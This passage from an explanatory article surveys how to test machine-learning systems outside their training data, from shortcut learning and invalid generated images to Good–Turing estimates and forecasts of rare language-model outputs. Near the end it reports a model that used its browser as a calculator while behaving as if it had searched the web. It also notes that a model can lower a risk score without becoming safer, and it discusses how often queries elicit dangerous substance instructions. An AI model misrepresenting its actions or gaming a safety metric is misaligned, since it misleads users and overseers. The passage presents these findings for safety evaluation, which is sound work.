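The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often to test them, and worst on groups for which a shortcut fails. Most blond people in the CelebA training data are women, so the models confidently classify blond men as not blond, and a method based on confidence overestimates the models' accuracy on them. Small groups alone do not cause the problem. When Yu and colleagues split PACS by type of object, which creates groups without a strong shortcut, the methods they tried averaged between 0.64 and 0.79.

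Newer methods have reduced the errors. *ALSA* (2025) reports an average error below 10% on every dataset in its comparison, while the competing methods exceeded 10% on at least one. But an error of nearly 10% can be too large for a system with a strict limit. No method of this kind can guarantee an accurate estimate under all conditions, because it gives the same estimate for the same inputs even if the correct answers have changed.

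### Changing the shortcut on purpose

If testers suspect a particular shortcut, they can vary its strength and measure the effect. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* for provenance, the source of each example. Hospitals write their notes differently, so a program that looks for mentions of drug abuse can learn to recognise the hospital instead. This shortcut works as long as such mentions remain much more common at one hospital than at another.

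The team trained text classifiers on two sources at a time, with the target label in about 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other. They then tested the classifiers on sets with different proportions, including one with the two percentages swapped. The overall shares of labels and sources stayed the same. Each score is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

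| Task | Ordinary training, proportions swapped | After removing examples to balance the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 83% | 87% |
| Deaths among hospital patients | 37% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 51% | 61% |

Across five training runs, a classifier's score on the original proportions did not reliably predict its score on the swapped ones. Five runs of the same method are weaker evidence about the general relation than Miller's comparison of thousands of different models, but they suggest that picking the run with the best score on the original proportions does not protect against poor performance on the swapped ones. Even using labels from the swapped data to choose the best point in training did not solve the problem.

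The strength of the link between source and label predicted accuracy outside the data far better. As the team varied that strength, a straight line fitted the scores with an R² of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three tasks. Tan and colleagues recommend measuring this line before deployment and then monitoring the link in incoming data. Monitoring requires estimating how common the label is at each source, which usually means labelling at least a sample. The study covers only two sources and two labels at a time.

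Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, use the same idea to choose between models that answer questions about images. Across 18 models, the ranking by errors on random objects had almost nothing to do with the ranking by false sightings of objects that the scene suggests but does not contain (rank correlation −0.15). They predict the error in a new setting as:

error on ordinary questions + reliance on the cue × share of questions on which the cue misleads

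For the model that uses backgrounds to identify cows and camels, the error rate is 5% plus 50% times the share of images with unusual backgrounds. To measure how much a model relies on such cues, Mohammad and Younis erase an object from 100 images, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask the model whether the object is there. They take the model's error rate on this question and subtract its error rate for an unrelated object that is also absent.

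The researchers fixed their predictions before testing on new images in which the scene was misleading for most questions. On two image collections, the model chosen by their method had an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model chosen the usual way. They predicted a similar gain on a third collection, COCO, but did not find one. The method also needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples to calibrate the program that estimates how often the cue misleads. It covers only cues that someone has thought to measure, and a model's reliance on the scene was a poor predictor of its reliance on text in the image.

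### Checking the relation in a new setting

Held-out accuracy is a reasonable way to rank models when the new inputs come from a similar collection process, the models learned from the same data, and their scores differ clearly. It is a poor way to rank them when a known shortcut may become less predictive, as can happen when a system moves to a new hospital.

Testers can check whether held-out accuracy predicts accuracy in a particular new setting by plotting one against the other for a set of models that range widely in held-out accuracy, using a labelled sample from the new setting. If the points lie on a line, testers should repeat the plot for each group that matters and for cases in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. A sample of 1,000 cases is enough to tell a model with 95% accuracy from one with 70%, but not from one with 94%.

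This check requires testing models outside the data, which the relation was supposed to make unnecessary. It therefore saves work only if developers will later compare many more models of the same kind. They have to repeat the check when they change the training data or start from a model with different prior training.

Success on one outside test is also weak evidence of success on another, because good models tend to do well on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes a correction for language models. For each outside test, it subtracts the score predicted from a model's inside performance, then checks whether the remainders are correlated across models. If models that beat their predicted scores on one test also tend to beat them on the other, the first test provides information about the second that inside performance does not.

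## Who decides what is a valid test and a right answer outside the data

Testers who go beyond the training data have to invent inputs and work out the right answers themselves, and they can get either wrong. Even a sound test becomes less informative once developers have used it to improve their system.

### Invented inputs that mean nothing

Testers of image classifiers often use a generator, a program that alters known images until the classifier changes its answer. Ordinary software can reject a meaningless input, as a square-root function does with a negative number, but a classifier gives one of its labels to any picture. A generator can therefore report a failure on an image that has no right answer. Combinatorial tests can also produce meaningless inputs, for instance by combining heavy snow with a temperature of 35 °C.

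Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured how often test generators produce invalid images. They ran three generators on four classifiers of handwritten digits and four of house numbers. To judge the generated images, they trained an autoencoder, which compresses images and then reconstructs them, on the same data as the classifiers. Autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so the researchers rejected every image whose reconstruction score fell below a threshold chosen to separate digits from pictures of clothes, animals and vehicles. By this standard, 42% of the generated images were invalid on average, and one generator produced no valid images.

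Invalid images also distort coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. In one network with 52 units, 100 valid tests activated 36 units and 100 invalid tests activated 35. Together they activated 42, so adding the invalid tests raised coverage from 69% to 81%. An invalid input to an ordinary program usually runs only the code that checks inputs and reports errors, but a meaningless image passes through the same units of a network as a meaningful one. A tester who aims for high coverage may therefore end up collecting invalid images.

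### What filters reject and people accept

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. They used five generators to make 1,080 images and recruited 220 people to judge them, two per image. The two assessors agreed on the validity of 914 images and judged 95 of these, about 10%, invalid. The invalid share was 4% for handwritten digits, 19% for house numbers and 9% for ImageNet photographs.

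They also tried two automatic filters based on autoencoders, one of them from Dola's team. On average, the filters agreed with the human judgments 78% of the time. People accepted most of the images, so a filter that accepted every image would have agreed with them 90% of the time. The table shows totals of the published counts for the 914 images.

| | Dola's filter | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Images the filter rejected | 256 | 136 |
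| Rejected images that people accepted | 216 | 107 |
| Invalid images the filter accepted | 55 | 66 |

People could label more than three-quarters of the rejected images. One generator redrew house numbers as black-and-white outlines. People recognised a digit in 46 of the 76 outlines they agreed on, but one filter rejected all 76 and the other accepted only one, which people had judged invalid. On ImageNet, the filters accepted everything, including patchworks in which people saw no real object. An autoencoder trained on such varied photographs can rebuild almost any image from familiar small details.

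A filter that rejects whatever looks unlike the training data removes the cases an outside test is meant to cover, while a looser filter lets nonsense through. Dola's figure of 42% therefore probably includes many images that people would accept. In the later study, the team's filter passed only 35% of the handwritten digits from one of the same generators, while people accepted 81%.

A valid image can still have the wrong label. Generators make small changes to an image with a known label and reuse that label, on the assumption that it still applies. Riccio and Tonella started every house-number test from a 5, but on average only 38% of the valid images produced still showed a 5. If a generator turns a 5 into a 1 and the classifier labels it "1", the generator records a failure even though the classifier is right. Searching for images that change the classifier's output tends to produce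 such cases, since changing what the image shows is one way to change the output.

Newer generators have the same problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds, including generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models, the method behind many text-to-image programs. The study used 364 human assessors instead of automatic filters, which check only whether an image resembles the training data, not whether its label has changed. The table shows results for the larger of two step sizes. An image is a genuine error if the classifier got it wrong, both assessors considered it valid and it still showed the original class.

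| Subject | Apparent errors, diffusion model | Judged valid | Genuine errors | Genuine share, diffusion model | Genuine share, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% | 44% |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% | 18% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% | 7% |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% | 27% |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% | 44% |

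Images on which the assessors disagreed don't count as valid here, so the true shares of valid images may be somewhat higher. Still, most of the 95 apparent errors on house numbers came from faults in the tests. The diffusion model did better on photographs and the GAN on digits, so testers can't assume that the more advanced generator gives better tests.

### Asking people only about the doubtful cases

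Human checks are slow, and Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, 2025) tried to reduce the work. Their industrial partner, which uses photographs to find defects in power lines, had images from South Korea and wanted to know how its system would perform in Canadian weather. It used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow, but only 54% of the resulting images were valid.

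The team's program compares each altered image with its original, using 13 measures of similarity. A classifier uses these measures to label the clear cases, people label some of the doubtful ones, and the classifier retrains on their answers. The experiment simulated the human reviewers with stored labels, so they never made a mistake. On the power-line images, the procedure reached 96% accuracy when the reviewers labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On a public set of small photographs, they had to label 49% and 82% to reach the same accuracies. The accuracy figures include the images the reviewers labelled.

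This approach partly avoids the dilemma, because a snowy image can count as a valid test even if no training image contains snow. But it needs an original photograph for comparison, so it can only check variations on scenes that someone has already recorded.

The study's validity rule also excludes some inputs that can occur. It rejects an image of a white-out because even experts could not find a defect in it, even though a camera will photograph white-outs in a Canadian winter. Testers can't score the system's answer on such an image, but they can use it in a robustness test to check whether the system flags it as unreadable. Conversely, people may easily recognise a dog in a digitally altered picture that no camera would take. Riccio and Tonella count such a picture as valid, but an error on it matters mainly if an attacker could supply it. It is therefore better to record separately whether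 an input could occur and whether anyone can say what the right answer is.

### Substitutes for a known answer

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For a held-out test, the oracle is the stored label. Outside the data, testers often check a relation that must hold between two outputs, which they can do without knowing the correct answer for either. For example, adding light snow to a photograph of a cracked insulator should not change the defects a system reports.

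Suppose two learned programs predict the braking distance of a truck on a wet road. If the truck slows at a constant rate, doubling its speed quadruples the distance. The testers don't know that the truck slows at 2.5 metres per second squared.

| | Distance at 20 m/s | Distance at 40 m/s | Ratio | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 80 m | 320 m | 4 | |
| Program A | 80 m | 160 m | 2 | Fails |
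| Program B | 40 m | 160 m | 4 | Passes |

Program A is right at the lower speed, but its predicted distance grows in proportion to speed. The relation exposes this error without any measurement. Program B, trained on dry roads, predicts half the true distance at both speeds but still passes. A single measured stop at 20 metres per second would reveal its mistake. Relations can extend a known answer to new inputs, but they can't entirely replace known answers. A defect detector that never reports anything would pass the snow test every time. Testers also need a reason to believe the relation holds in the new conditions. If the brakes overheat at high speed, a correct program would fail this test.

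Testers can compare the answers of several systems, as DeepXplore does with networks trained on the same data. If two networks disagree about a digit, at least one is wrong, though a person may have to decide which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks may make the same mistakes. Suppose three networks are each wrong on 10% of unfamiliar inputs. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of inputs. If half of each network's errors come from a shortcut that all three learned, all three are wrong on at least 5%.

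In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review research on learned models that predict the consequences of actions. Developers use these models both to build planners and to test them. Wang and colleagues warn that even a detailed simulator may leave out the same things as the system being tested. They also distinguish simulators built from physical equations, which may have explicit limits of validity, from learned simulators, which depend on their training data.

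To check a planner, they recommend starting from one situation and scoring the same set of plans twice, once with the planner's own model and once with an independent reference. The difference that matters is

selection regret = reference score of the best feasible plan − reference score of the plan the planner chose

Suppose a robot's model scores three routes 9, 7 and 5, so the robot takes the first. An obstacle blocks that route, but it is hidden from view, so the model no longer accounts for it. An independent reference model that does account for it scores the routes 2, 7 and 5. The regret is the best reference score minus the chosen route's reference score, or 7 − 2 = 5. If the reference model also misses the obstacle, it scores the first route 9, the regret is 0 and the planner passes the test. Even a good reference model compares only the plans it receives, so regret can be low when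 every plan is dangerous. Wang and colleagues recommend this procedure but do not present it as an established standard.

Written rules are easier to inspect, but designers first have to define "safe" as conditions that a program can check. A rule against collisions would not cover a robot that spills hot liquid. People can judge the context of an action, though they don't always agree. In Ghobari's study, two trained labellers disagreed on about 13% of the images, and the company's experts then had to check whether each defect remained after the change of weather.

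A language model can judge far more cases than people can, but testers then have to measure the judge's errors too. As with run-time monitors, false reports can outnumber real ones. If a system is wrong on 1% of inputs and the judge misjudges 3% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, about three-quarters of the errors it reports will be false. Wang and colleagues ask developers to name the oracle behind every result, measure how well it agrees with others where possible, and state which aspects of reality it leaves out.

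### A benchmark that rewarded guessing

Visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image. Systems can often guess the answer without using the image, because in the usual training data most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". Researchers built the VQA-CP benchmark to penalise such guesses. They sorted the questions into 65 types by their opening words, then divided them between training and test sets so that answers common in training were rare in the test.

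Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that three common practices had defeated the benchmark's purpose:

- Most published methods relied on knowing how its builders had divided the questions. Some in effect learned to prefer answers that were rare in training.
- VQA-CP had no official validation set, so many researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training.
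- To check that a method still worked on ordinary questions, researchers retrained it on another dataset with more balanced answers. They were then testing a different model, and the retraining hid the damage.

To demonstrate the problem, the team wrote a program that ignores the image and answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to how common each answer was in training. Suppose that for one type of question, 90% of the training answers are "yes" and 90% of the test answers are "no". The program answers "no" 90% of the time, so it is right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the test questions.

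Its actual results were close to this. The first column of the table uses held-out questions from the training set, and the others use the VQA-CP test.

| Method | Yes/no, held-out | Yes/no, test | Numbers, test | Other answers, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | 79% | 43% | 12% | 44% |
| The same model, with its first choice forbidden | 44% | 82% | 28% | 22% |
| Random answers, as common as in training | 70% | 26% | 9% | 3% |
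| Random answers, inverted | 55% | 83% | 49% | 0% |

Inverted guessing beat the best published methods in the comparison, which scored 73% on yes/no questions and 31% on number questions. Teney and colleagues also made a more conventional method that scored 55.4% on the whole test, above the best published score of 52.0%. This method lost ten points on held-out questions from its own training set, but after the usual retraining the measured loss was less than three points.

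They recommended testing the same model on both kinds of data and focusing on questions with many possible answers, because the right answer is harder to guess. They also suggested that new benchmarks include several kinds and degrees of shift, so that developers could not succeed by reversing a single pattern.

### Choosing a model with the test data

In domain generalisation, a method learns from several domains and then faces a new one. A domain is a set of examples collected under one set of conditions, such as photographs or sketches. Researchers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a common test system called DomainBed, presented in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training examples, with eight specialised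 methods on seven datasets.

| How the settings are chosen | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy on training domains left out one at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy on examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, while using the test domain to choose settings gained about two points. Choosing settings by holding out one training domain at a time comes closest to imitating a new domain, but it did worse than using held-out examples from all the training domains. Most of that drop came from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain.

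The same dataset shows how a careless comparison could mislead. One method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every training domain. It scored 51.8% when tuned on held-out examples and 70.2% when tuned on the test domain. Ordinary training scored 52.0% and 58.5% in the same two cases. A researcher who tuned only the new method on the test domain would report an 18-point advantage, but the method had no advantage when neither was tuned on that domain.

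Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. Any such rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data, and developers can't check that assumption in advance. They also asked researchers to limit and disclose any use of the test domain. In their own experiments, they allowed each method 20 evaluations on the test domain. They mention adding random noise to every reported score as another option, so that developers learn less from each evaluation.

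### Domains that pretraining has already covered

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarks for unseen domains contradictory, because every evaluation uses the domain that is supposed to be unseen. It also notes that a developer who starts from a pretrained model indirectly uses the entire dataset that model was trained on.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined how much of a network's success on a new domain comes from pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs. They compared training the whole network on the new task with training only its last layer, which leaves most of the pretrained network unchanged. When the test domain was photographs, training only the last layer gave 97.7% accuracy and full training gave 97.4%. When it was sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, the figures were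 45.9% and 77.1%. Much of the success on photographs therefore came from pretraining, not from the domains that the methods were supposed to learn from.

They proposed two fixes. The first is to train from scratch or to pretrain on images without labels. With unlabelled pretraining, full training again did better than training the last layer alone. The second is to test each model on several new domains with the same settings, so that developers can't tune it to one of them. Using the test data to choose settings raised accuracy by 1.26 points with one test domain and by 0.72 points with three in one dataset. Across four groups of domains, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%, though it was already small.

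Pretraining on the web makes it much harder to find an unseen domain. Sketches were new to a network that had learned only from photographs, but collections of web images such as LAION also contain sketches, paintings and cartoons. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how much this matters by selecting two training sets from LAION, one of natural images and one of renditions such as drawings. Models trained on each set were tested on the style it excluded. They still had the difficulties known from ImageNet models, and the paper concludes that training on web data creates only an illusion of generalising to new domains.

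People can infer too much from a good score on new sketches. If the model has learned from similar images on the web, the score is ordinary held-out evidence. A customer whose inputs resemble web images still benefits from that training, but the score is little evidence of how the model will handle images the web lacks, such as those from a new kind of medical scanner. To test for that, developers need examples that they know were absent from training, which is even harder for language models whose training data are unknown. They also have to limit how often they use each collection of test examples.

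## How much finite testing can say about cases nobody has modelled

Testers can't write a test for a case nobody has thought of, but they may still have to show that such cases are rare enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes a safety requirement that developers demonstrate "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Statisticians have several ways to estimate the frequency of events that have not yet happened, all of which start from a random sample of the conditions of use.

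### No failures in n tests

If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. This bound is much tighter than the margin of 4.3 percentage points that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the same number of tests. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports it in the medical literature as early as 1975.

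Showing that a system fails less than once in a million tests takes about 3 million tests without a failure. A fleet that completes 1,000 drives a day would need more than eight years. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million tests, and if engineers change the system to fix the fault, strictly they have to start again. The system must also be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in a million tests has a 5% chance of completing 3 million without a failure, while one that fails once in 10 million has a 74% chance.

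The rule gives an upper limit on the true rate, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators use it for side effects that no patient had in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it this way can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. After a trial of 300 patients, the limit is 1% even if the drug never causes the side effect.

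Ruling out new kinds of failure takes more data than ruling out a known one, because someone has to notice them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers audited about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that the audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. With 95% confidence, they could then rule out new kinds that occur in more than 0.003% of conversations. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower for a single known failure. At 0.003%, a kind of misbehaviour could still occur 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

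### How often the next case is of a new kind

Testers can also use Good–Turing estimation to predict how often they will meet something new, whether or not the system fails on it. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

Suppose engineers record n drives and sort them by kind, such as "cyclist overtakes on the right".

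1. Let p be the probability of one kind. The chance that it is absent from the n drives and then turns up on the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The chance that it turns up exactly once among the n drives is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because its one appearance could be on any of them.
3. Dividing this by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the first result when p is small.
4. Adding up over all kinds, including those nobody has met, gives

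chance that the next drive is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds that occurred once / n

The engineers don't need to know any of the probabilities, or how many kinds exist, to estimate the chance that the next drive is of a new kind. If 40 kinds each occurred exactly once in 1,000 drives, that chance is about 4%. Reviewers don't have to list the kinds in advance either. They can add one when they see a mattress on the road, for example, as long as they would have sorted that drive the same way whatever else was in the sample.

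The estimate is too high on average, but by at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points here, and chance can cause a larger error. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that for large n the worst possible mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, proves that it is 0.608/n. For 1,000 drives, that worst case is a typical error of 2.5 points, and no other method could guarantee a typical error below about 1.6 points.

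The worst case requires about 1,170 equally common kinds, and most samples give a better result. Both papers also derive an approximate formula that uses the numbers of kinds that occurred once (N₁) and twice (N₂):

mean squared error ≈ [2N₂/n + (N₁/n)(1 − N₁/n)] / n

If 15 kinds occurred twice in the 1,000 drives, the typical error is 0.8 percentage points, so the engineers can be fairly sure the true figure is a few percent.

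Finite testing can't tell engineers much about the chance of meeting a new kind of drive when new kinds are very rare. Suppose every drive is of one of a few common kinds, except for one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 drives will miss the rare kind about nine times in ten, and the estimated chance that the next drive is of a new kind will then be zero. That estimate is off by only 0.01 percentage points, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs to know whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can reliably estimate this chance accurately in relative terms, however large the sample.

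### From new kinds to failures

If no test has failed, *STADS* treats the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the probability that an error remains undiscovered, because any such error must belong to a kind that has not occurred yet. The bound covers only errors in the search space of the program that generates the tests.

For the 1,000 drives, this bound is 4%, while the rule of three gives 0.3%. The two figures are compatible and more useful together. The 40 drives that were the only ones of their kind can serve as a sample of new kinds, provided that developers did not use them for training. If the system handled all 40 correctly, its failure rate on new kinds is below 7.2% with 95% confidence, and 7.2% of 4% is again about 0.3%. In a city where half of all drives are of new kinds, a customer should then allow for a failure rate of up to 3.6%, assuming the new kinds there are no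 harder than those 40.

### Kinds and distances

The estimate depends on how the engineers sort the drives into kinds. If they count all drives with a cyclist as one kind, few kinds will occur only once and the estimate will be low. If they also separate drives by the cyclist's exact speed and the bicycle's colour, nearly every drive will be the only one of its kind and the estimate will approach 100%.

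Many inputs don't fall into natural kinds, but testers can use distances instead. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends Good–Turing estimation to the chance that a new input lies farther than a chosen distance from every earlier one. The estimate is the share of sample points with no other sample point within that distance. In the earlier example with two squares of four training points each and one lone point, only the lone point has no neighbour within 1 unit, so the estimate is one in nine, or 11%. It is 100% at a distance of half a unit and zero at 8 units.

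Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies the related question of how likely a new case is to resemble exactly k earlier ones. Engineers could use this to estimate how often the system will face inputs for which it has only one or two similar examples. Yi proves that using similarity in place of identity raises the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. The proven limits on the error are loose for small samples. For k = 1, they allow a typical error of 15 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 1.5 with 100,000. The proof also requires testers to define what counts as similar before they see the data.

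### Blind-spot mass

A system may also be unreliable on kinds of input that it has seen only a few times. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore propose to measure how much of a system's use involves states with fewer than τ examples, where a state is a combination of conditions such as an activity and the position of a sensor:

blind-spot mass B = sum of the probabilities of all states with fewer than τ examples

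The accuracy of any system then splits into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in supported states + B × accuracy in blind states

Pal and colleagues measured blind-spot mass on 1,674 short recordings from wearable motion sensors, covering 12 activities, and on 275 hospital admissions, which they grouped by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. With τ = 5, it was 0.949 in both. They conclude that about 95% of use falls in states with too little data, and that this is a general property of deployed systems.

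The 95% figure depends mostly on how finely the recordings are divided into states. A second motion dataset, with 1,533 recordings, has 14 states when sorted by activity alone. The rarest has about 50 recordings, so the blind-spot mass at τ = 5 is zero. Adding the tilt of the sensor makes 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement makes 78. Even then, states with fewer than five recordings can hold at most about 20% of the data, since 77 states with four recordings each make up only 308 recordings. The 95% comes from a still finer division of the first dataset, which must have split its 1,674 recordings into nearly 400 states.

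In the hospital data, 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred fewer than five times. The other 14 shared at most two codes. Rare codes affect so many admissions mainly because the sample is small and spread over many possible diagnoses. With more admissions, the common diagnoses would occur at least five times. The agreement between the two figures to three decimal places is weak evidence of a general law, because a coarser or finer division of the motion data would have given a different number.

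The calculation also leaves out states nobody has seen. Pal and colleagues use each state's share of the sample as its probability, so a state missing from the sample gets a probability of zero, even though they present the method as an application of Good–Turing estimation. At τ = 1, where blind-spot mass is the chance of meeting an unseen state, their method always gives zero, while the Good–Turing estimate for the 1,000 drives was 4%. The difference is smaller at τ = 5, where the Good–Turing version counts the share of the sample in states with at most five examples instead of at most four. For the hospital data, this gives between 94.9% and 96.7%.

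Both versions assume independent samples. In the second motion dataset, each recording lasts five seconds and a new one starts every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring recordings share half of their data. An unusual movement will normally appear in two recordings, which leaves few states that occur only once. All the recordings also come from two people, so a Good–Turing estimate based on them would be too low for a third person.

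Pal and colleagues' formula, which they call a ceiling on accuracy, limits accuracy only if the system does badly in blind states. With a blind-spot mass of 95%, a system that is right 98% of the time in supported states and 90% of the time in blind ones is right 90.4% of the time overall. Systems often do well in states with no examples, as the materials models did with most of the elements left out of their training. Blind-spot mass is more useful for deciding where to collect data, since it can be split by state to find the largest gaps. Engineers can also weight each state by the harm an error would do, so that a missed fall counts more than a missed walk.

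### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

Under the rule of three, a test the system barely passes counts the same as one it passes easily. Tests are more informative if testers can measure how close the system came to failing.

A language model can give different answers to the same query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows a given behaviour, such as useful instructions for making a dangerous substance. A query that the model refused in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) confirms that testing one answer per query can miss such risks. One model in that paper gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when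 sampled once per query, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per query.

The forecast has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line at the high end.
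3. Fit the line and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

If p is the highest probability typically found among a set of queries, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if p is 10⁻⁸ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² (1%) for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ (10%) for 100,000.

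Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They forecast from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast quantity | Straight line through the top ten | Bell curve |
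|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, though many of the probabilities were extremely small. When the team forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The straight-line method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time and the bell-curve method did so 72% of the time, which matters because underestimates give developers false confidence.

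The test queries and the later ones came from the same generator. Jones and colleagues say they study only a change in the number of queries, not in what people ask, and note that attackers may adapt to the model.

The line can also fail without such a shift. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this can happen when a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest. In one of their constructed tests, such prompts make up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while 891 later prompts have a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary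 prompts and carry little information about the dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its highest scores follow a line. This greatly reduced the forecast error, but they warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

Another way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to work towards it in steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) look for extremely long answers. They find the prompts with the longest answers, search near them for prompts with still longer ones, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million. The team needed as few as 200 evaluations in some cases, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution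 that the team built from another model's vocabulary, and the results varied substantially with the choice of that model. The team says its probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Cases outside the sample or its description

All these methods estimate the frequency of cases that could have been in the sample but weren't. If conditions change or an attacker chooses the inputs, the estimate no longer applies. For example, an airline that starts flying heavy cargo aircraft will exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, no matter how many passenger flights it has recorded.

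Even a small difference between the test and real use can matter more than the size of the sample. Williams and colleagues predicted how often a new OpenAI model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They took real conversations and had the new model write the next answer. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A larger sample from the same simulated environment would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected this error.

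The methods also can't count differences that the description leaves out. If engineers sort take-offs by speed and altitude, and every class in their records contains at least two take-offs, the Good–Turing estimate is zero. The first take-off in unusually warm air falls into a familiar class, so it doesn't count as new. The same is true of any hyperpolation along a variable that nobody recorded.

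Testers can at least check whether the sample still represents current conditions. If the estimate of 4% is right, about 40 of the next 1,000 drives should be of kinds absent from the first 1,000. If there are 120, either conditions have changed or the first drives were not a random sample, and the engineers should not rely on limits calculated from them. To find differences between drives that the description doesn't record, reviewers have to look at the recordings, especially those in which the system behaved unexpectedly on a kind of drive it normally handles well.

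## Testing language models whose training data are unknown

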